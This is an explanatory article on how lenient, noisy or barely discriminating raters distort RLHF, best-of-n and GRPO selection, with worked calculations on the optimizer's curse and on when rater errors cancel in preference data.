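# How unreliable raters shape which AI outputs are reinforced

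## How ratings become rewards, and the ways raters err

A large language model is trained in two broad phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In post-training, its developers shape how it answers by collecting ratings of its outputs and adjusting the model to reinforce the kinds of output that scored well, which means making them more probable. A rater is anyone or anything that scores or compares outputs, whether a person, a language model prompted to act as a judge, or an automatic checker such as a set of software tests. Developers want each rating to measure quality, meaning the property of the output that the rating stands for, such as accuracy or helpfulness. Nobody observes quality directly, and raters measure it with different kinds and amounts of error.

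Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training into three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer. Only preference fine-tuning explicitly uses ratings, but the other two often depend on them as well. Developers can choose the example answers by score, and a program that verifies answers is also a rater that makes errors.

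### Three routes from a rating to a reward

Suppose a model that summarises news articles writes a summary that is accurate and readable but leaves out the article's most important figure.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads this summary next to another summary of the same article and marks the better one. The developer collects many such choices and fits a reward model to them, that is, a model that predicts the score an output would get. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that output A beats output B depends only on the difference between their latent scores:

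P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A is one point ahead, the chance is 73%, and if A is two points ahead, it is 88%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these chances unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the remaining steps. Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce outputs with high predicted scores, while a penalty keeps the model close to where it started.

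On this route, the summary with the missing figure may never receive a reward itself, but it can influence the reward model's predicted scores for many other outputs. If the person overlooked the omission, other people's choices may outweigh the mistake, but if they tend to overlook the same thing, the reward model will learn the mistake. The basic formula also assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, which Liu and colleagues consider unrealistic for most real datasets.

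Developers can also keep the best-scoring outputs and discard the rest. The model writes, say, sixteen summaries of the article, a rater or reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the winner. A single score matters a great deal because it can determine whether the flawed summary becomes the example to imitate or is discarded. Best-of-n uses the same selection step when a user asks a question, returning the highest-scoring of n outputs with no further training. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger n can make results worse when the reward model is flawed, because a wider search finds more outputs that score well because of its errors.

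The most direct route uses the rater's score as the reward. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. A fixed judge model, Qwen3-14B, reads the prompt, the output and a reference answer and gives a score from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of outputs to one prompt, four in this case, and rewards each relative to the others:

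advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

Suppose the judge gives four summaries the scores 4, 6, 6 and 8. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Now suppose the judge overlooks the missing figure in the second summary and gives it a 9 instead of a 6. The advantages become −1.43, +1.17, −0.39 and +0.65. The flawed summary now gets the strongest upward push, and the push for the best one falls by more than half. The third summary goes from neutral to penalised, although its own score did not change.

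Many pipelines break the score into a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics for medical questions. The judge decides whether an output meets each criterion, and the reward is the summed weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. A rubric for the summary might give 5 points for reporting the main event, 3 for the key figure, and −4 for an invented quotation. If the summary meets only the first criterion, it earns 5/8, or about 0.63. If the judge wrongly credits it with the key figure, the reward rises to 1; if the judge wrongly finds an invented quotation, the reward falls to 0.13. An automatic checker may have only one criterion, such as whether the program passes its tests, in which case any error moves the reward from one end of the scale to the other.

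All three routes involve selection, in the broad sense of any step that keeps, rewards or reinforces outputs because they scored higher than others.

### A simple model of a rater

One equation covers most of what can go wrong with a score:

score = a × q + b + noise

Here q is the quality of the output, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across outputs. Discrimination, a, is how strongly the rater's scores respond to differences in quality. Leniency, b, is the rater's constant tendency to score higher than other raters for the same quality, and a negative b is severity. Rater noise is variation unrelated to quality, with mean 0 and a standard deviation, σ, that is large for erratic raters.

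The table compares four invented raters, each scoring a good summary (q = 1) and a poor one (q = −1). The last column assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent across scores.

| Rater | a | b | σ | Average score, good summary | Average score, poor summary | Chance that the poor one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.2% |
| Lenient | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
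| Barely discriminating | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 29% |
| Erratic | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 24% |

The lenient rater puts the two summaries in the right order as often as the careful one does. Leniency causes errors when scores from different raters are compared. A poor summary that the lenient rater scored at 0.5 then ranks above an average summary that the careful rater scored at 0.

Judge models differ widely in how harshly they score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score the same 977 Brazilian student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. Yet their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, 0.50 and 0.53, because a constant offset doesn't affect correlation. On a separate set of English essays, the judges' average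 scores differed by 15 to 33% of the score range, while those of two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

A rater who barely distinguishes between outputs gives nearly all of them the same score, so a modest amount of noise is enough to scramble their ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, found something close to this among the fifteen people who scored news summaries for OpenAI on a seven-point scale. One rater gave mostly middling scores. Most of the others rarely gave low scores and often gave a 7, but the scores alone don't show whether the summaries were good or the raters could not tell them apart.

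Judge models can compress the scale too, though Sunkavalli's evidence is mixed. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of that is an artefact, because the essays a human marked very low include some marked too low, so a second set of marks will tend to be higher. The English essays had a second human mark, which made it possible to correct for this. After the correction, the compression remained on two of the four essay sets, was absent on one and was reversed on the other.

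The erratic rater is right on average but unreliable on any one output. About one time in six, this rater gives the poor summary a score above 1, the average for the good one. The careful rater does so about once in 30,000. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. Because the prompts were not identical, some of those gaps may reflect real differences between the outputs, but the inconsistency does not seem limited to a few careless people.

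Noise in this sense can be systematic. If a judge model always adds a point for bullet points, the error is still noise because it has nothing to do with quality. In Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance in the essay scores, differences between repeated runs of the same judge on the same essay made up 7.8% of the total, while lasting disagreements between particular judges about particular essays made up 14.3%. Averaging repeated calls shrinks only the run-to-run part, which is why Sunkavalli found that repetition made scores more stable without bringing them up to human accuracy.

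The equation simplifies by treating the score as a straight-line function of quality, and raters do not always use a scale that way. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine language models with human annotators on a hate speech questionnaire. On the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' answer categories did not line up in a consistent order from mild to severe, although the models agreed well with one another. The equation also keeps a, b and σ fixed. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) builds on the standard statistical models of exam marking and allows for raters whose severity and consistency change during a session. The straight-line version is enough for following how selection affects scores.

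### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in a rater's scores that comes from quality. For a rater with a = 1 it is

reliability = Var(q) / (Var(q) + σ²)

With Var(q) = 1, the careful rater in the table (σ = 0.5) has a reliability of 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the erratic rater (σ = 2) has a reliability of 1/5 = 0.2. When a is not 1, a² × Var(q) replaces Var(q), which gives the barely discriminating rater a reliability of about 0.14, lower than the erratic rater's. Leniency does not affect a single rater's reliability, because adding a constant to every score leaves the variance unchanged. Differences in leniency do add variance, however, when a pipeline pools scores from several raters, and in Sunkavalli's data, differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the total variance.

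A rater's reliability depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. If Var(q) is 0.25 instead of 1, the careful rater's reliability drops from 0.8 to 0.5, even though the rater hasn't changed. In GRPO and best-of-n, the competing outputs come from one model answering one prompt, so they may be close in quality. A rater who did well on a test set that mixed excellent and terrible outputs can do much worse on these outputs.

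A score's reliability is the square of its correlation with quality, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a reliability of 0.25. The scores from Sunkavalli's judges had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human marks. Those figures probably understate how well the judges track quality, since the human marks contain errors too.

### Why raters differ

Some of the differences come from who the raters are and how developers hire them. Liu and colleagues list differences in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A rater with different values can look just like one who is making mistakes. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contrast AI rating with educational testing, where companies use large pools of trained markers, many of them committed to the work for years. AI developers often hire through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects, and their pools may be smaller, less trained and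 less motivated. A few unusual raters in a small pool can shift the labels noticeably.

Working conditions may also affect ratings. Tired people make more mistakes, people paid by the item have a reason to hurry, and vague instructions leave each rater to decide hard cases alone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that prolonged strain could shift which answers raters prefer, and that the shift could be shared by everyone working under the same conditions. If so, collecting more labels from the same workforce would not average it out. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not yet measured such a shift.

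A developer who picks a judge model also picks its characteristics as a rater, usually without knowing what they are. In a comparison of 33 models, Sachdeva and Boudol found that those scoring higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), which in their setting meant less likely to label a comment hateful. A routine upgrade can also change the rater. In Sunkavalli's study, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores for the same essays by 133 points on average.

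### Whose scores decide

A rater's average accuracy only partly predicts how well a model trained on its scores will turn out. Plesner and colleagues tested this by training small Qwen3 models with GRPO under a range of judges and having three much stronger models grade the results. Accuracy did help, since the weakest judge, LFM2 24B, left the smallest model worse than it had been before training. But Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed about equally well with the strong models on hard medical questions, with F1 scores (a standard measure of agreement) of about 0.76. Training with Gemma 4 26B gave one of the best results, while Qwen3 8B ended up worse than with no training when it judged its own training.

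The experiment does not show why. One possible reason, according to Plesner and colleagues, is that agreement statistics count every verdict equally, while training depends on how the weighted rewards rank outputs to the same prompt. An error changes little if the output was going to lose anyway, but it determines what the model learns if it lifts a mediocre output to the top. When raters who differ in leniency, discrimination and noise score competing outputs, the highest scores, which determine what is reinforced, come disproportionately from erratic and lenient raters rather than the most reliable ones.

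## Why picking the highest scores favours erratic and lenient raters

In a simple example, a model has written a large pool of outputs whose quality, q, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each output goes at random to one of two raters, who scores it once, and the developer keeps the 5% of outputs with the highest scores. Because the assignment is random, both raters see equally good outputs on average. If the raters were alike, each would therefore supply about half of the kept outputs.

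### An erratic rater and a careful one

The two raters here are the careful one (σ = 0.5) and the erratic one (σ = 2) from the earlier table, whose scores are simply quality plus noise. Variances of independent quantities add, which gives the spread of each rater's scores:

careful: √(1 + 0.5²) = 1.118

erratic: √(1 + 2²) = 2.236

Both sets of scores centre on 0, but the erratic rater's scores spread twice as widely. The cut-off for the top 5% is the score t that satisfies

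½ × P(Z > t / 1.118) + ½ × P(Z > t / 2.236) = 0.05

where Z is a standard normal variable. Trial and error gives t ≈ 2.92. For the careful rater that is 2.61 standard deviations above the mean, and only 0.45% of scores get that far. For the erratic rater it is 1.31 standard deviations, and 9.55% of scores do. The erratic rater's share of the kept outputs is therefore 9.55 / (9.55 + 0.45), or about 95%.

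Noise gaps smaller than fourfold also matter. If the noisier rater has σ = 1 instead of 2, that rater still supplies 69% of the top 5% of scores and more than 80% of the top 1%. A small share of erratic raters can also have a large effect. If one rater in ten has σ = 2 and the rest have σ = 0.5, that tenth supplies 37% of the top 5% and 79% of the top 1%.

Annotators in real datasets differ in reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated a reliability score for each annotator in two preference datasets. In MultiPref the average was 0.646, with a long tail of annotators below 0.4, and in HelpSteer2 the scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. These scores make a pool of equally reliable raters seem implausible, but they can't be used in the example because they are not shares of variance.

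The erratic rater's outputs reach the top because that rater's scores are widely spread, but not all unreliable raters have widely spread scores. The barely discriminating rater from the earlier table is even less reliable than the erratic one, but nearly all of this rater's scores are close to 0. When paired with the careful rater, the barely discriminating rater supplies about 3% of the outputs in the top 5%. The pipeline then fails instead by ignoring good outputs that happened to go to someone who rarely gives a high score.

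### Expected quality given a score

The next step is to find out how good the kept outputs are. When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. The covariance between quality and a score is Var(q), because the noise is unrelated to quality, so the slope is the rater's reliability. With a = 1 and mean quality 0, this gives

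expected quality given score s = reliability × (s − b)

The formula subtracts the rater's leniency and then shrinks the remainder towards the average. The multiplier is 0.8 for the careful rater and 0.2 for the erratic one. A 4 from the erratic rater and a 1 from the careful rater therefore predict the same quality, 0.8, but a pipeline that ranks by raw score puts the 4 far ahead.

To get the average quality of the kept outputs, first find their average score. For normally distributed scores this is the standard deviation times φ(z) / P(Z > z), where z is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ is the height of the standard normal curve:

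careful: 1.118 × 0.01307 / 0.004464 = 3.27

erratic: 2.236 × 0.1697 / 0.0955 = 3.97

Multiplying by each rater's reliability turns average scores into average quality.

| | Careful rater | Erratic rater |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scores above the cut-off | 0.45% | 9.55% |
| Share of the kept outputs | about 5% | about 95% |
| Average score of the kept outputs | 3.27 | 3.97 |
| Average quality of the kept outputs | 2.62 | 0.79 |

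The erratic rater scored 95.5% of the kept outputs, which have a mean quality of 0.794, only somewhat above average. The careful rater scored the other 4.5%, which are excellent, with a mean quality of 2.62. The mean quality of all kept outputs is therefore 0.955 × 0.794 + 0.045 × 2.62 = 0.88.

The top 5% would have had an average quality of 1.84 if the careful rater had scored everything, and 0.92 if the erratic rater had. Even 0.92 is slightly better than the mixed pool's average, so giving half of the work to a much better rater made the result worse. This happens because the developer now keeps almost the top 10% of the erratic rater's outputs instead of the top 5%, and very few of the careful rater's.

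### A lenient rater and a careful one

In the second example, both raters have σ = 0.5, but the lenient one adds a point to every score, which shifts that rater's distribution to the right without changing its shape. The same calculation gives a cut-off of about 2.51. This is 2.25 standard deviations above the careful rater's mean and 1.35 above the lenient rater's, so 1.2% of the careful rater's outputs and 8.8% of the lenient rater's are kept. The lenient rater therefore supplies about 88% of the kept outputs.

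A one-point gap is a plausible assumption. With that gap, differences in leniency account for a sixth of the total variance in scores, the same share that Sunkavalli found for differences in severity among twelve judge models.

Leniency does much less damage than noise here, even though the shares are similar. The kept outputs have an average quality of 1.62 for the lenient rater, 2.32 for the careful one and 1.71 overall. The overall average would be 1.84 if neither rater were lenient. The lenient rater can still tell good outputs from bad ones, so the outputs that reach the top are good, though not quite the best available. The mistakes happen near the cut-off. An output that the lenient rater places exactly on the cut-off has an expected quality of 0.8 × (2.51 − 1) = 1.21, compared with 2.01 for one that the careful rater places there. In the first example, the corresponding figures were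 0.58 for the erratic rater and 2.34 for the careful one.

The two faults also respond differently to stricter selection. For an output with score s, the odds that it came from the lenient rater rather than the careful one are e^(0.8s − 0.4), and the odds that it came from the erratic rater rather than the careful one are ½ × e^(0.3s²). At a score of 3, both are about 7 to 1. At a score of 5, they are 37 to 1 for the lenient rater and about 900 to 1 for the erratic rater, whose odds grow faster because they depend on the square of the score. Noise makes extreme scores more common, so it matters more as the cut-off rises.

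| Share of outputs kept | From the erratic rater | Average quality | From the lenient rater | Average quality | Average quality if both raters are careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.54 | 67% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 70% | 0.83 | 79% | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.88 | 88% | 1.71 | 1.84 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 1.09 | 93% | 2.24 | 2.38 |

Tightening selection from the top 20% to the top 5% raises the average quality of the kept outputs by only 0.05 when the pool includes an erratic rater, compared with 0.59 when there are two careful raters. Unreliable raters can therefore make stricter filtering look ineffective, which might lead a developer to conclude wrongly that the outputs are all about equally good.

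The same rater can be both erratic and lenient. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* split the annotators in a dataset of harm ratings, PluriHarms, at the median of inconsistency. The less consistent half rated the same kind of material as less harmful, by 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In a pipeline that rewards harmlessness, these annotators would be both erratic and lenient. If the rater in the two examples had both faults (σ = 2 and an extra point), outputs scored by that rater would make up 99.7% of the top 5%, and the average quality of the top 5% would be 0.79. But the association comes from one dataset, and in another domain erratic raters could be more severe, which would partly offset the effect.

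### The optimizer's curse

Selection also makes scores misleading when a single rater is right on average. By the formula for expected quality, an unbiased score that is s above the average overstates quality by an expected (1 − reliability) × s. Picking the highest scores therefore picks those with the largest expected overstatement.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the standard example. Three options are each worth 0. Someone estimates the value of each, with independent normal errors (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and picks the option with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The gap grows with the number of options, to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a figure of about 2 for thirty.

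The example does not depend on the normal distribution. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, because the winner has the highest estimate. The winner's true value is at most that of the truly best option. So the winner's overstatement is at least as large as the error in the estimate for the truly best option. That error averages zero, so the winner's overstatement averages zero or more.

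Equally good options are the worst case, because all the differences between their estimates are noise. When the true values are further apart, the chooser picks the best option more often and the disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler corrected their figures in 2007 for three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ. For Δ = 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. Best-of-n may be closer to the worst case, because its outputs are closely matched.

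The curse is worse with the erratic rater than with the careful one. With quality varying as before, if the careful rater scores ten outputs, the winner's score averages 1.72 and its quality 1.38. If the erratic rater scores them, the winner's score is higher, averaging 3.44, but its quality is lower, averaging 0.69. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula for the overstatement as σ × √(1 − reliability) × m, where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same relation to a model's proposed improvements to itself, where the best-measured proposal's true advantage over the average is its measured advantage times the reliability.

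Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse is about over-optimistic estimates, not bad decisions. This is right for a single rater whose noise is the same for every output. Correcting for that noise shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which doesn't change their order. The highest-scored output is still the best bet, and the developer only needs to expect less from it. But when different raters score the competing outputs, the factors differ and the order can change, so picking the highest score can be the wrong decision.

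One reader of Muehlhauser's post illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labelled 50, which is almost exact. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels can be off by up to 19, and in the reader's draw five of them are labelled above 50. Someone who picks the box with the highest label, 60, gets 45 coins, while the best box ranks sixth.

Arbuzov gives an extreme example in which ten people estimate the value of the same item, nine with noise and one perfectly. The perfect estimate is the highest only if all nine others err on the low side, a 1 in 512 chance. Likewise, if one of ten equally good outputs goes to a perfect rater and each of the others to a noisy one, the perfectly rated output has only a 1 in 512 chance of getting the highest score.

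### Unequal noise and the size of the selection

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same mechanism in hiring and university admissions. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) consider two groups of candidates with the same distribution of true quality. A decision maker has an unbiased estimate of each candidate's quality, but the estimates are noisier for one group, and the decision maker doesn't know this or ignores it. The researchers prove that picking the highest estimates under-represents the low-noise group when fewer than half of the candidates are selected, and the high-noise group when more than half are. At exactly half, neither group is under-represented.

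The effect reverses when a developer keeps most of the candidates, because a noisy estimate is more likely to be very low as well as very high. Selecting 80% of the candidates means rejecting the lowest 20%, and the noisy group supplies most of those. In the example of the careful and the erratic rater, 70% of the outputs discarded this way come from the erratic rater, whose share of the remaining dataset is then 45%. The error with a light filter is therefore to discard decent outputs that an erratic rater disliked, whereas a strict filter keeps mediocre ones that such a rater liked.

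In one numerical example, Emelianov and colleagues gave one group a noise of 3 and the other a noise of 0.2. The average quality of the selected candidates rose as the selection widened from the top 10% to the top 30%, whereas under a sensible selection rule it would be expected to fall. Below 10%, hardly anyone from the low-noise group got in, and widening the selection let in good candidates from that group.

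The proofs assume a very large pool and normally distributed quality. In simulations with only 20 candidates, the results were close to those for an infinite pool, and a skewed (Pareto) distribution of quality gave a similar pattern. The assumption that both groups have the same distribution of quality matters more. In a test with the entrance exam marks of 384,977 Indian students, the researchers added artificial noise to the marks, with more noise for women than for men. When the difference in noise was large, taking the same proportion of each group improved the average quality of a small selection by up to about 30% compared with selecting on the noisy marks alone. When the noise levels were similar, equal proportions made the selection about 2% worse, because more men than women had very high marks.

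Assigning outputs to raters at random satisfies that assumption. A pipeline that routes difficult prompts to experts, or a new model's outputs to a new judge, doesn't assign them at random. If the outputs scored by one rater dominate the top in such a pipeline, they may simply be better.

The direction of the bias also depends on how the decision maker uses the estimates. Ranking by raw score over-represents noisy estimates, but Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022) note in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* that a decision maker who first converts each estimate into an expected quality will select fewer candidates from the high-noise group when the selection is small.

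### When the effect arises

Erratic and lenient raters gain an advantage only if outputs scored by different raters compete with each other. If one rater scores all the outputs to a prompt, that rater's leniency doesn't affect which output wins. The rater's noise still makes the choice of winner more random, but it doesn't favour any output in advance. The problem can return at a later step, for example if different prompts have different raters and the developer keeps the highest-scored outputs across all prompts.

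Selection also has to be strict, or at least uneven in its effects. GRPO discards nothing, but if different raters score the outputs in a group, those scored by an erratic rater will tend to be the most strongly reinforced or discouraged.

Strictness here means the share of outputs kept, and a fixed pass mark can behave differently. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) shows that when the share kept is fixed, less noise always gives a better set of selected values. With a fixed pass mark, more noise can raise the average quality of the outputs kept, because it also changes how many are kept. A developer who discards every output scoring below −3 will keep 99.6% of the careful rater's outputs, with an average quality of 0.01, and 91% of the erratic rater's, with an average quality of 0.08. The erratic rater looks better only because the pass mark is so low that the careful rater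 rejects almost nothing. The study also weights selection mistakes by how far each value lies from the pass mark, and by that measure noise never helps.

Finally, the effect depends on noise remaining in the scores when the developer selects outputs. Averaging several independent scores of the same output reduces the noise, since the variance of the average is σ² divided by the number of scores. The average of sixteen independent scores from the erratic rater would be as reliable as one score from the careful rater. If both raters score every output once and the developer selects on the average, the top 5% has an average quality of 1.44, compared with 0.88 when each output gets one score from one of them.

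Errors that raters share do not average out. Arbuzov calculates that averaging the judgments of twelve evaluators whose lasting biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias about as much as using 1.1 independent evaluators would. Several judge models from the same family might have similarly correlated biases. A shared error matters less when comparing raters, because it doesn't favour one rater's outputs over another's, but it can still give the wrong kind of output the highest scores.

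Averaging can create unequal noise even when the raters are all alike. If some outputs have one rating and others have ten, the averages for the outputs with one rating are noisier, so those outputs will be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. School rankings show the same pattern, because a small school's average is based on few pupils and varies more. Arbuzov cites an analysis of Pennsylvania test scores by the statistician Howard Wainer, in which six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3% in the state, four times the number expected if size made no difference. Pipelines that collect extra ratings only for disputed outputs, or that lose some ratings to failed calls, also average unequal numbers of ratings.

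### Evidence from real pipelines

No published study appears to have measured which raters scored the outputs at the top of a real RLHF reward distribution. The case for the effect rests on the mathematics, the evidence that raters differ, and similar patterns such as the school rankings.

A developer with the right records could easily make the missing measurement by taking the highest-scored few per cent of outputs, finding the share that each rater scored, and comparing it with that rater's share of all outputs. Outsiders often can't do this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets typically contain the prompt, the outputs and the preferred choice, but that rater identifiers are not reliably available. Preference datasets also have no individual scores to rank, and the final rewards come from a reward model rather than directly from the raters, so the two-rater example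 would need changes to apply to training on preferences.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the nearest measurement, tested how well a single judge model's scores identify the best of four outputs to the same prompt. The scores correlated at 0.47 with quality over the whole dataset, but choosing by them captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. In the simple model used here, the share of the possible gain a rater captures equals the correlation between scores and quality among the competing outputs, so a correlation of 0.47 within each prompt would have captured 47%. The judge was better at recognising which prompts had good answers than at distinguishing between answers to the same prompt.

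This result supports the claim that selection can perform much worse than a judge's overall accuracy suggests. The study did not compare raters within one selection, so it does not test whether most of the selected outputs are ones scored by erratic or lenient raters. It also did not train a model on the results.

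## When rater errors cancel in preference data and reward models

In the two-rater examples, each output had a single score, and outputs scored by different raters competed directly. RLHF usually compares outputs and fits a reward model to those comparisons before reinforcing anything. Some rater errors cancel in the comparison and others average out in the fitting, but some become part of the reward. To judge whether a dataset is vulnerable to this last kind of error, a developer mainly needs to know which raters' scores compete with each other.

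### One rater compares two outputs

Suppose a rater privately scores outputs A and B and picks the higher one. If each score is a × q + b + noise, the difference between them is

score_A − score_B = a × (q_A − q_B) + noise_A − noise_B

Leniency, b, has dropped out because it adds the same amount to both scores.

The way a rater uses the scale doesn't affect which of two outputs wins either. Let x and y be the rater's impressions of the outputs, including noise, and let f be the rule that turns impressions into scores. If f is strictly increasing, whether or not it is linear, then f(x) > f(y) exactly when x > y, so the output that made the better impression gets the higher score.

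Noise does not cancel. If it is normally distributed, the chance of picking the worse output is

P(error) = Φ(−a × |q_A − q_B| / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Only the ratio a/σ matters here. It is 0.4 for the barely discriminating rater and 0.5 for the erratic one, so the two make similar numbers of mistakes, even though the erratic rater dominated the top raw scores and the barely discriminating one hardly appeared among them.

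The Bradley-Terry model can express this ratio as a multiplier, β, on the difference in rewards. Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of how closely an annotator's choices follow the underlying rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses its inverse, a temperature. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving the difference in rewards, so a rater who was right 90% of the time on some pair would be right only 75% of the time.

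A rater's leniency cancels only if it is the same for both outputs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, mention raters who systematically favour the response on the left. Randomising the positions keeps this habit from favouring any particular kind of output, although the habit still causes errors. A preference for long answers does not cancel, because the two outputs differ in length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators in several pipelines tend to choose the longer response, and that RLHF then amplifies a slight skew in the data.

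Some datasets also record how much better the winner is, so the rater's use of the scale matters again. HelpSteer2, for example, has strengths from −3 to 3. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested how much errors in these strengths matter by corrupting the labels and training a reward model on them. With clean labels, the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, was 0.843. Moving every label one step up or down at random gave 0.846, and moving only some of them gave 0.81 to 0.83. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered accuracy to 0.757, and replacing all of them lowered it to 0.532, close to guessing. Because the steps were in random directions, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a rater always exaggerates.

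### One rater scores every candidate for a prompt

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) analyses RLHF in a setup where one labeller ranks all the candidate responses to a prompt. The argument about two outputs applies to every pair in the ranking, so the labeller's leniency and use of the scale cancel again.

If the developer uses the differences between a rater's scores, only leniency cancels. A rater with a = 1 scores a good and a poor summary two points apart on average, and a rater with a = 0.2 scores them 0.4 points apart. Prompts that happened to go to the first rater then count five times as much. GRPO removes this difference by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

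Rounding can also undo the cancellation, because a rule that gives different impressions the same score is not strictly increasing. If a lenient rater gives three of four summaries a 7 out of 7, the scores don't show which of the three the rater thought was best. Any later choice among them based on these scores is random, even though one rater scored them all.

Rankings still contain rater noise, and one error can affect several pairs. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairs, and each output appears in three of them. If the rater overrates one output, up to three pairs can be wrong for the same reason, so the six pairs contain less information than six separate comparisons.

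A developer can safely assign different prompts to different raters, as long as the developer only compares outputs for the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the preference probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. But this also means that within-prompt comparisons don't determine how rewards for different prompts compare, so a developer who keeps the outputs with the highest reward-model scores across all prompts is selecting them partly by arbitrary constants.

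### Different raters score different candidates

If rater 1 scores output A and rater 2 scores output B, the difference is

score_A − score_B = (a₁ × q_A − a₂ × q_B) + (b₁ − b₂) + noise_A − noise_B

and nothing cancels unless the raters happen to be alike. Suppose the two outputs are equally good, and A goes to the lenient rater (b = 1.5, σ = 0.5) and B to the careful one. Output A then wins 98% of the time. Even if B is better by a full unit of quality, A still wins 76% of the time.

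If outputs are assigned to the two raters at random, this bias becomes something like noise. The lenient rater favours neither kind of output in the long run, but many more labels are wrong. The better output wins 62% of the time, compared with 92% if both raters are careful.

Raters also cause errors by using the scale differently. A rater who barely discriminates gives an excellent output (q = 2) an average score of 0.4, which is lower than the 1 that the careful rater gives a good one. At the bottom of the range, this rater's scores for terrible outputs are higher than the careful rater's scores for poor ones.

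When two equally good outputs are compared, the one scored by an erratic rater is no more likely to win, because the noise is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. It gains an advantage only when there are three or more candidates. If an erratic rater scores one of four equally good outputs and careful raters score the other three, the output with the erratic rater comes first 35% of the time instead of 25%, and last 35% of the time as well. If a developer trains on pairs of the highest-scored and lowest-scored outputs, that output appears in 69% of the pairs instead of 50%.

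A dataset with "chosen" and "rejected" columns looks like a set of direct comparisons, but the developer may have built the pairs from scores that different raters gave separately. If so, the dataset has the weaknesses of separate scores, including differences in rater leniency. Having the same few raters score every candidate and averaging their scores solves the leniency problem, because the average leniency is then the same for all candidates.

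### Absolute scores pooled across prompts

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the pointwise approach, in which a reward model learns to predict each output's score or label directly instead of learning from comparisons. Because one rating is not subtracted from another, each score includes the rater's leniency and use of the scale as well as the noise.

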